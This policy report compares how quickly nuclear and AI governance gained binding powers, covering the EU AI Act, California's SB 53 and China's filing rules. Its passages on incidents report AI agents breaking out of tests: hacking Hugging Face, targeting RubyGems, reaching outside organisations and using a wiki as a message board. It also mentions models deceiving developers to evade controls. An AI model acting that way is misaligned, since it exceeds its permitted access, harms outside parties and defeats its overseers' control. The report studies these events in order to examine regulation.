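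| 93 | Order a developer to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission may first negotiate, and can make a company's promises binding |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*), sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, disobeying an order and refusing access to a model. A company therefore cannot limit its losses by keeping inspectors out and accepting a small fine. Neither the British nor the American institute has this mandatory access.

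The powers took effect long after the office was set up. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed risks with the companies. A developer that neglected its duties during that year was breaking the law, but the Commission could neither compel an answer nor impose a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

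The day the AI Office's powers began was probably the most important in its history, but it did not change the number of EU institutions. Someone counting institutions would have counted the Office in full two and a half years earlier.

Later amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. They did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

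National governments have been slow too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission can supervise frontier models without the national authorities, but they will enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses.

### The code of practice

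The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that follows the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while one that doesn't must show in another way that it meets the same duties. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and told other companies to expect more requests for information. On the three legal scales, the Act provides obligation and delegation, and the code adds precision.

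The safety chapter requires a written framework for managing severe risks, much like the ones companies first promised at Seoul, but the Commission can now demand the framework and fine a company whose risk management falls short of the Act. This is some of the best evidence from AI that voluntary practice can influence binding law. The companies' pledges helped to show what a legal duty might require, but they did not persuade the EU to create one, since EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit.

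### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

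Some leading developers received no request in August because they were already talking to the Commission. That changed after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their tests in a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen confirmed in October that the office had begun sending requests, but did not name the companies.

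This sequence illustrates reasonably well what a legal power adds. When a company gives an incomplete answer, the British institute can only ask again, while the Commission can back its request with a possible fine of 3% of turnover.

By early December the Commission had not announced any use of its stronger powers, such as a recall or a fine. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, had said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October. Under that draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

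Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is timid about enforcing the AI Act. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law within months. Its early cases led to no fines in the first year, but platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw it investigating.

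### Incidents that may not count

The EU's reporting duty depends on a vague definition. A developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and its corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
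- a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or only loosely described.

Lawyers disagree about whether even the best-known case, the Hugging Face hack, had to be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that it may fall outside the definition of a serious incident because it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the company did have to report it, but that future incidents might not have to be reported. Non-binding Commission guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice is more exact. A signatory should send its first report within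 five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Accounts conflict on whether the company reported a third case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board.

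The weakness of the reporting duty is that the company decides, at least at first, whether an incident is serious enough to report, and it usually knows much more than anyone else about what happened. The Commission can demand details under Article 91, but only once it knows there is something to ask about. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached a health statistics website, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. A reporting duty with a vague threshold leaves room for similar delays in Europe.

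It is also disputed whether the Act applies to models in testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several of the summer's incidents happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation", built around placing products on the market. The Commission replies that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Developers must also notify the Commission of powerful models while still developing them, which would make little sense if the Act applied only from release. But no court has settled the question, and it is hard to see how the Commission could recall a model that is not yet on the market.

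### California's Senate Bill 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. The vetoed bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models.

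SB 53 instead relies on existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports from developers, and the attorney general enforces the law in court. The Act provides for one new body, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the consortium has no authority over developers. A count of new bodies could easily include it and miss the part of the law that binds companies.

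The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who must do it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses | All frontier developers |
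| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year | Large developers |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part | Large developers |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large developers |
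| Give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns | Large developers |

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

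A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own published framework. Courts can therefore enforce the kind of promise companies made at Seoul. However, the maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for Google. Companies also write their own frameworks, so the threat of penalties gives them a reason to promise less.

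SB 53 does not require a licence, an independent audit or the state's approval before a release. It gives officials no right to test a model and no power to stop one. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind this approach. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the disclosures.

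So far the law has improved trust more than verification. The state can compare a company's statements with its published framework and receive reports from whistleblowers, but it cannot examine the model. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later ones. That defence is reasonable if companies disclose enough to be useful.

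The incident-reporting rules may require companies to disclose little. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts by AI agents had clearly met the definition by the end of November 2026.

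Other states have already used SB 53 as a model. Laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the start of 2027, define an incident in essentially the same way but shorten the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, so a count of new institutions would rise by one for New York but not for California, even though the two states impose very similar duties.

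### China's filing rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other agencies in July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August, eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company or laboratory that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

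A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an official filing, and in practice that means most public chatbots. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers against official requirements.
2. It submits the results to the regulator's local office, with details of the data, its lists of banned keywords and its test questions.
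3. Officials put questions to the model themselves and may send the company back to make changes.
4. The national regulator accepts the filing, and the company can open the service to the public.

China's filing requirement works much like a licence, because companies wait for approval before they launch. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August 2023, in the first group of approvals. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

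The regulator can also inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. It can order corrections and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. Fines come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy.

The assessment covers 31 risks, which a technical standard of February 2024 lists in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

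Most of this has little to do with the severe dangers that the AI institutes study. The standard does tell companies, in general terms, to take seriously the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself or help to make weapons. But its detailed tests concern content, such as what a model says about the Communist Party, so a model could pass them and still be good at hacking.

The rules are still somewhat relevant to safety. The regulator now has staff and procedures for examining models before launch, and it could add questions about weapons or cyber attacks without a new law. China also requires companies to report some incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with such requirements for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

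A count of new AI institutions would miss all of this, because the internet regulator was already nearly a decade old. The count would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. That would place the start of Chinese AI governance a year and a half too late, at the launch of a body with no regulatory powers.

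### The six questions for three laws

| Question | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the authorities compel information? | Yes; documents and answers under Article 91 | In part; companies must publish frameworks and report incidents and internal risks | Yes; companies must explain training data and algorithms |
| 2. Can they inspect or test? | Yes, under Article 92; lawyers dispute how far this covers testing before release | No right to do so under SB 53 | Yes; officials test public services before launch and can inspect them later |
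| 3. Can they make rules or license? | Guidance and some changes to thresholds; no licence | No; officials can recommend changes to the legislature | Yes; the filing works much like a licence |
| 4. Can they stop an activity? | Yes; they can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | No | Yes; they can hold back or suspend a public service |
| 5. Can they punish? | Yes; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes, through the courts; up to $1 million per violation | Yes; warnings, suspension, and fines under other laws |
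| 6. Have they used any of these powers? | Yes; formal requests since August 2026, but no announced fine or recall | Hard to tell; incident reports are confidential, and the first public summary is due in 2027 | Yes; approvals since August 2023 |

China's authorities have more powers than California's on every question in the table, but they use them mainly to control content. California has the weakest powers over developers, though SB 53 explicitly addresses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The EU has strong powers and a mandate to address the most severe risks, but it has had little time to use those powers.

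### Why the delays differ

Critics of the EU's law often complain that it came too late. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face only weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, timing that a European association of small technology companies called "an uncomfortable coincidence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

| | Signed or issued | In force | Developers' duties began | Enforcement possible |
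|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| California | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| China | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

After each law was finished, its powers became usable in about 26 months in the EU, three months in California and five weeks in China. Part of the difference comes from what each law required. The Chinese agencies needed no vote in a legislature and extended a filing system they already used for recommendation algorithms. California's law mostly required documents that several large companies were already publishing. The EU set up a new office, wrote a code of practice with the industry and prepared to test models itself.

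That explains some of the EU's delay, but it doesn't justify all of it. The AI Office may have needed two years to prepare to evaluate a frontier model. Demanding documents doesn't require a laboratory, and EU lawmakers could have let that power begin with the duties in August 2025. Most of the leading developers still signed the code a year before anyone could fine them, probably in part because they knew the date was coming.

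### Whether the laws bind the right things

A law can be strict about matters that have little to do with the worst dangers. China's rules are the clearest example, but the EU's and California's laws also have gaps. The EU's recall power is strongest over models on sale, but several recent incidents happened in tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or moved to a different model. California's computing threshold will go out of date, as the one in Biden's order would have.

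A law with gaps still gives governments something specific to fix, and they can extend existing powers fairly quickly, as Congress did for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law, and can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Pandit suggested that the Commission could clarify which precautions it may require, including limits on internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. None of this guarantees that the rules will improve, and legislators can also postpone them, as they did with the AI Omnibus.

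### Staff

The Commission has much stronger powers than Britain's AI Security Institute but fewer specialists than it needs. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, roughly the size of the British institute's technical team two years earlier. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. In October 2026, Uuk's newsletter was still reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

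A small team with legal powers can make others do much of the work. The Commission can require a company to produce evidence of safety and appoint outside experts to test a model. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the office should concentrate on them. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, according to Cornelißen. But someone still has to recognise misleading answers, and companies can pay people with that skill far more than the Commission can.

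California has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since its Office of Emergency Services had never evaluated AI models. The office has begun to hire people who know the subject, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. Reading incident reports takes less expertise than testing models, so the state may need only a small staff for the duties in SB 53. It would need many more people if the legislature gave it a right to inspect.

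The Commission also faces political pressure, which extra staff would not prevent. In July 2026, the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the developers that the Commission might fine under the AI Act are also American. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the Act is enforced for years, and that period ends in early February 2027.

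## The cases compared by both measures

The table below lists the main nuclear and AI cases, with the date each began and the date its legal powers became usable. "Part" means a power covers only some of the activity or comes in a weaker form. "Consent" means the body can test only what the owner agrees to show it.

| Case | Began | Powers usable from | Compel information | Inspect or test | Make rules or license | Stop an activity | Punish | First known use of a power |
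|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | January 1946 | Never | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| US Atomic Energy Commission | August 1946 | August 1946; bans on private fissionable material 60 days later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through courts | January 1947, takeover of plants and material |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | July 1957 for assisted projects; far more widely after 1970 | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | 1961, first general safeguards rules |
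| Euratom | January 1958 | January 1958 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Inspections early on; took over a company's management in 1990 |
| AI summits and company pledges | July 2023 | Never | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| China's generative AI rules | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | August 2023, first approvals |
| US reporting duty | October 2023 | January 2024 to January 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | January 2024, first reports |
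| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Not yet | No | Consent | No | No | No | None |
| US institute (CAISI) | November 2023 | Not yet | No | Consent | No | No | No | None |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | 24 August 2026, formal requests |
| Network of AI institutes | 2024 | Never | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| UN AI panel and dialogue | August 2025 | Never | No | No | No | No | No | None |
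| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Part | No | No | No | Through courts | None made public |
| US export controls | Law of 2018 | 2018 | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes | 12 June 2026, for an AI model |

Three of the four nuclear bodies had binding powers from the start. For AI, a new body is a much poorer sign of new power. Five of the ten AI entries carry binding powers, but only the EU's involved a new regulator. China, California and the US government gave the work to existing offices, so a count of new bodies would leave out four of the five. It would instead include the summits, the network, the UN panel and the British and American institutes, none of which can compel anybody.

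In 1945 no government had an office with the expertise to inspect a reactor, so taking control of nuclear energy meant creating one. By 2023 governments already had internet regulators and export-control offices, and could add AI to those offices' duties. Counting new bodies therefore understates AI governance where an existing office has gained a new power. It also overstates AI governance where the new bodies are advisory.

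### Days since Hiroshima and ChatGPT

To compare speed, this report counts days from 6 August 1945 for nuclear energy, when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and from 30 November 2022 for AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The UN General Assembly created its commission on 24 January 1946, 171 days after Hiroshima. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

| Nuclear event | Days | AI event | Days |
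|---|---|---|---|
| UN commission created, 24 January 1946 | 171 | China's rules in force, 15 August 2023 | 258 |
| US Act signed, 1 August 1946 | 360 | Bletchley summit opens, 1 November 2023 | 336 |
| Agency's statute in force, 29 July 1957 | 4,375 | UN AI panel created, August 2025 | About 1,000 |
| Euratom treaty in force, 1 January 1958 | 4,531 | California's law in force, 1 January 2026 | 1,128 |
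| | | US export-control order, 12 June 2026 | 1,290 |
| | | EU enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |

Counting from the discovery of fission in December 1938 would add more than six and a half years to every nuclear figure. If AI is improving faster than nuclear technology did, the same delay in days leaves AI governance further behind the technology.

### How the ranking changes

AI's lead is largest, at 11 years, when the Bletchley summit (day 336) is compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency (day 4,375). But the Agency had legal rights of inspection from its first day, whereas the summit created none.

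The first international event of any kind came after 171 days for nuclear energy and 336 days for AI. If summits are excluded because they leave no permanent body behind, the closer match for the UN's nuclear commission is the UN's AI panel, which took about 1,000 days. No worldwide body has binding powers over AI, but AI is not yet behind nuclear energy on that measure, because the Agency took 12 years and the same period for AI ends in late 2034.

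National bodies give a similar result. The Soviet Union set up its Special Committee in the same month as the bombing, while the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute appeared nearly five months after ChatGPT's release.

AI leads on the count of new institutions, but that lead took time to develop. By the end of 1946, about seventeen months after Hiroshima, governments had created six nuclear bodies. Seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, the AI count was about the same: the British, American and Japanese institutes, the EU's AI Office, a UN advisory panel and the Bletchley summit. The institute network, the newer UN bodies and most of the summits came later.

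For binding authority, the natural comparison is between national laws, and the result depends heavily on which AI measure counts as the first.

| First AI authority | Days after ChatGPT | Compared with the US Act of 1946, on day 360 |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules | 258 | AI faster by 102 days |
| US reporting duty | About 14 months | Nuclear faster by about two months |
| California's law | 1,128 | Nuclear faster by 768 days |
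| US export-control order | 1,290 | Nuclear faster by 930 days |
| EU enforcement powers | 1,341 | Nuclear faster by 981 days |

China's rules mostly regulate what chatbots say, and the US Act of 1946 mainly served secrecy and weapons, so neither is a good example if a law has to aim at public safety to qualify. Critics of the optimistic argument who want to leave China out for this reason would have to leave out the US Act too. If any strong legal power over the technology qualifies, both laws do, and AI was slightly quicker.

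A better reason to set China aside is that its regulator has little authority over the American companies that build most frontier models. That leaves a comparison between the United States in 1946 and the United States now. The US government took 360 days to pass a nuclear law with every power in the table, and 1,290 days to use any power to stop an AI model. It introduced a reporting duty for AI much sooner, but dropped it after a year.

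When officials turn a general law to a new purpose, its first use for that purpose is a more sensible date than its passage. The export-control order rests on a 2018 law, but nobody knew the law could be used this way, and lawyers still dispute whether it can. Dating the order from 2018 would absurdly mean that the United States was ready for ChatGPT four years before it appeared.

Britain passed an Atomic Energy Act about 15 months after Hiroshima, but four years after ChatGPT's release it still has no law on frontier AI models. Legislating was easier in 1946, though, because the government ran the nuclear programme itself and did not risk offending foreign companies.

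The EU is harder to place because it isn't a national government. Its closest nuclear counterpart is Euratom, which also has powers over companies in several countries and is backed by the same court. On that comparison, AI governance was almost nine years faster. But Europe in 1945 had no common institutions and was recovering from a war, while the EU in 2022 had a parliament, a civil service and decades of product law. Part of that difference therefore reflects European integration more than alertness to AI.

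The totals for nuclear energy and AI are closer than either side usually suggests. In August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada had legal powers over nuclear energy. Four years after ChatGPT's release, China, the EU, California and the US government had some legal power over AI developers. The nuclear laws generally gave governments more control. The US government, for example, owned the plants.

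### Which measure predicts results

A high score on either measure is worth having only if it goes with better results. AI's record is too short to test whether it does, and there were too few nuclear institutions. Researchers have tested it on air pollution, where many countries have made rules for decades and emissions can be measured.

Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2012), in *Regulatory policy outputs and impacts*, studied clean-air rules in 24 democracies from 1976 to 2003. An earlier version, by Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, sets out the method in detail. They listed 20 things a government might regulate, such as sulphur dioxide from coal plants or the lead content of petrol, and 12 kinds of instrument, from bans and taxes to voluntary agreements. They then scored each country as follows:

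- Density goes up by one when a government regulates a new item or adds an instrument, and down by one when it drops an item or an instrument.
- Intensity goes up by one when a government tightens an existing instrument or applies it to more people or activities, and down by one when it loosens or narrows one.

Intensity is therefore also a kind of count, in which halving an emission limit scores the same as cutting it by 2%. Knill and colleagues considered measuring the size of each change, but found no fair way to compare a higher tax with a lower emission limit.

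The results they wanted to explain were emissions of carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides per unit of GDP. Their simplest model has roughly this form:

log(emissions per unit of GDP) = country constant + β × (policy score a year earlier) + other factors

The other factors include income, growth, industry, trade and urbanisation. The country constant accounts for permanent differences between countries, so β reflects changes within countries. A negative β means emissions fall as the score rises. Density and intensity rose together so closely that the researchers had to test them in separate models.

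Intensity did better in this first test. For sulphur dioxide, β was −0.0029 for density and −0.0055 for intensity, so each extra rule was associated with about 0.3% lower emissions and each tightening with about 0.55% lower emissions. The scores have slightly different spreads, so the next table shows the difference in emissions associated with one standard deviation of each score (about 19 points for density and 23 for intensity).

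| Pollutant | Typical rise in density | Typical rise in intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 5% lower | 12% lower |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3% lower | 7% lower |
| Carbon dioxide | No clear difference | 3% lower |

These figures aren't good support for measuring how strict rules are, because the relationships they show didn't hold up in stricter tests. Over these decades rules accumulated in almost every country while emissions per unit of GDP tended to fall, and two steady trends will appear related even if neither affects the other. Knill and colleagues tried to deal with this first by adding the previous year's emissions to the model, and then by looking only at year-to-year changes. In both versions, neither density nor intensity had a statistically significant effect on any of the three pollutants. Income and urbanisation predicted emissions better, though not for every pollutant.

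In the published article, Knill and colleagues conclude that changes in clean-air rules cannot be "unconditionally associated" with changes in emissions. They suggest that the link may depend on implementation, since a strict rule can have no effect if nobody enforces it.

The null result may be too pessimistic, because the models estimated the effect after one year and an operator may need several years to refit a power station. In *Environmental policy stringency and CO2 emissions*, an OECD study of 30 countries and more than 50 sectors, a one-unit rise in an index of policy strictness was associated with emissions 4% lower after two years in a typical sector and 12% lower in the longer run. If AI rules work at a similar pace, four months of EU enforcement is far too short a period to judge their effect.

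A newer study gives more support to counting policies. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,917 climate policies in 43 countries between 2000 and 2022. Each additional policy was associated with about 0.055% lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, so a hundred more would be associated with a reduction of roughly 5%. Using a measure of strictness instead of the number of policies gave similar results. The two measures are again highly correlated, so the study can't show which of them accounts for the lower emissions.

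It also reports that climate policies were associated with faster emission cuts in countries that had a dedicated energy or climate ministry, and in members of the International Energy Agency, which has no power to order cuts. This is some of the better evidence that institutions matter in their own right. Too few countries had an advisory body for long enough to isolate its effect, and advisory bodies are the closest match for many of the new AI institutions. Countries that take climate change seriously are also more likely both to create a ministry and to cut emissions, which could account for part of the result.

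In *The more the better?*, Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues (2020) tested whether the results of rules depend on the staff and money available to carry them out. They measured the stock of environmental rules in 13 European countries from 1980 to 2010, using 48 targets and a dozen kinds of instrument. More rules improved the environment where administrative capacity also grew, but not in general. Without that growth, inspectors may neglect the new rules, or take time from the old ones to enforce them.

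This is a reason to use both measures together for AI. Britain has built up expertise but hasn't given its experts rules to enforce, while the EU has passed demanding rules but is short of people to enforce them. Based on the evidence of Limberg and colleagues, neither approach is likely to achieve much alone.

Large successes also seem to be rare. The OECD's *What works* (2025) describes a search through more than 1,500 climate policy measures in 41 countries, which found 63 cases of substantial emissions cuts, or about one for every 24 measures. The total number of measures would therefore be a poor guide to how many had a large effect. The other measures were not necessarily useless, since a policy that lowers emissions gradually may never produce a drop large enough to stand out.

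These studies apply only loosely to AI. Clean-air rules target a steady quantity that instruments can measure, but the worst AI risks are rare events, so a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the rules work. Pollution rules also apply to thousands of factories and millions of cars. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen important developers, so an order to one of them may matter more than a hundred general measures.

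The optimistic argument about AI also counts different things from the clean-air data. It counts summits, institutes and pledges, most of which add nothing to intensity. The clean-air data include voluntary agreements, but only as one of twelve kinds of instrument. Knill and colleagues expect density and intensity to rise together in a young policy field, because any new law starts from nothing and so adds to both. If they are right, counting laws would be a reasonable shortcut for AI.

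The research supports counting legal powers slightly more than counting new institutions, but support for both measures is limited. There is better support for measuring the capacity to enforce rules than for measuring the number of rules or their strictness alone.

### From pledges to law

Defenders of counting can reply that voluntary measures will turn into binding ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this case for AI, describing soft law as a transitional tool that can build trust and momentum towards treaties. One of its models is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among governments to coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. Wassenaar is an ambiguous example because it dates from 1996 and has never become a treaty, but its members write its control lists into national export laws, which bind companies.

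Whether soft law becomes binding probably depends on why governments chose it. Soft law is easier to agree on than a treaty, and it lets governments learn before they commit themselves when nobody knows how a technology will develop. Governments also give up less sovereignty under soft law, and parties with different interests or unequal power can compromise more easily. A binding agreement makes promises more credible, but it is harder to negotiate and correct.

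A rule that is soft because of uncertainty has a fair chance of hardening, since uncertainty tends to shrink with experience. Testing methods for AI are a good example. A government's wish to protect its sovereignty, however, may be just as strong in ten years, and the American vote against the UN's scientific panel looks more like a case of this.

The best AI case of hardening is the published safety framework. METR dates the first voluntary ones to September 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments of May 2024 drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The EU's code of practice included a framework in July 2025, and California made one compulsory for large developers from January 2026. A practice that three companies had started became a legal duty in a little over two years without a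 catastrophe, whereas for credit rating agencies the same change took a financial crisis.

In its findings, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that it is making reporting mandatory because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law replaces a patchwork of self-regulation with a statutory system. Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025) calls the EU's code the first major effort anywhere to turn broad AI safety principles into enforceable measures.

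The law can also apply to companies that ignored the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese companies among the Seoul signatories without a published framework. Mistral later signed the whole EU code. If Mistral or any of the Chinese companies puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it will have to manage the risks whether or not it feels bound by the Seoul pledge.

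SB 53 does not include the Seoul pledge to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds. It requires a large developer to describe how it considers risk assessments and precautions when deciding on a release, and to follow its own framework. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore enforce a promise to hold back a dangerous model only while the developer keeps that promise in its framework.

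The bill was originally stronger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes the bill's author accepted to address opponents' concerns.

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
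| Who could update which developers it covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader | Several types count only if they cause actual harm |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, interprets the whole bill as an attempt by its author, Senator Scott Wiener, to move away from the direct mandates in the proposal Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

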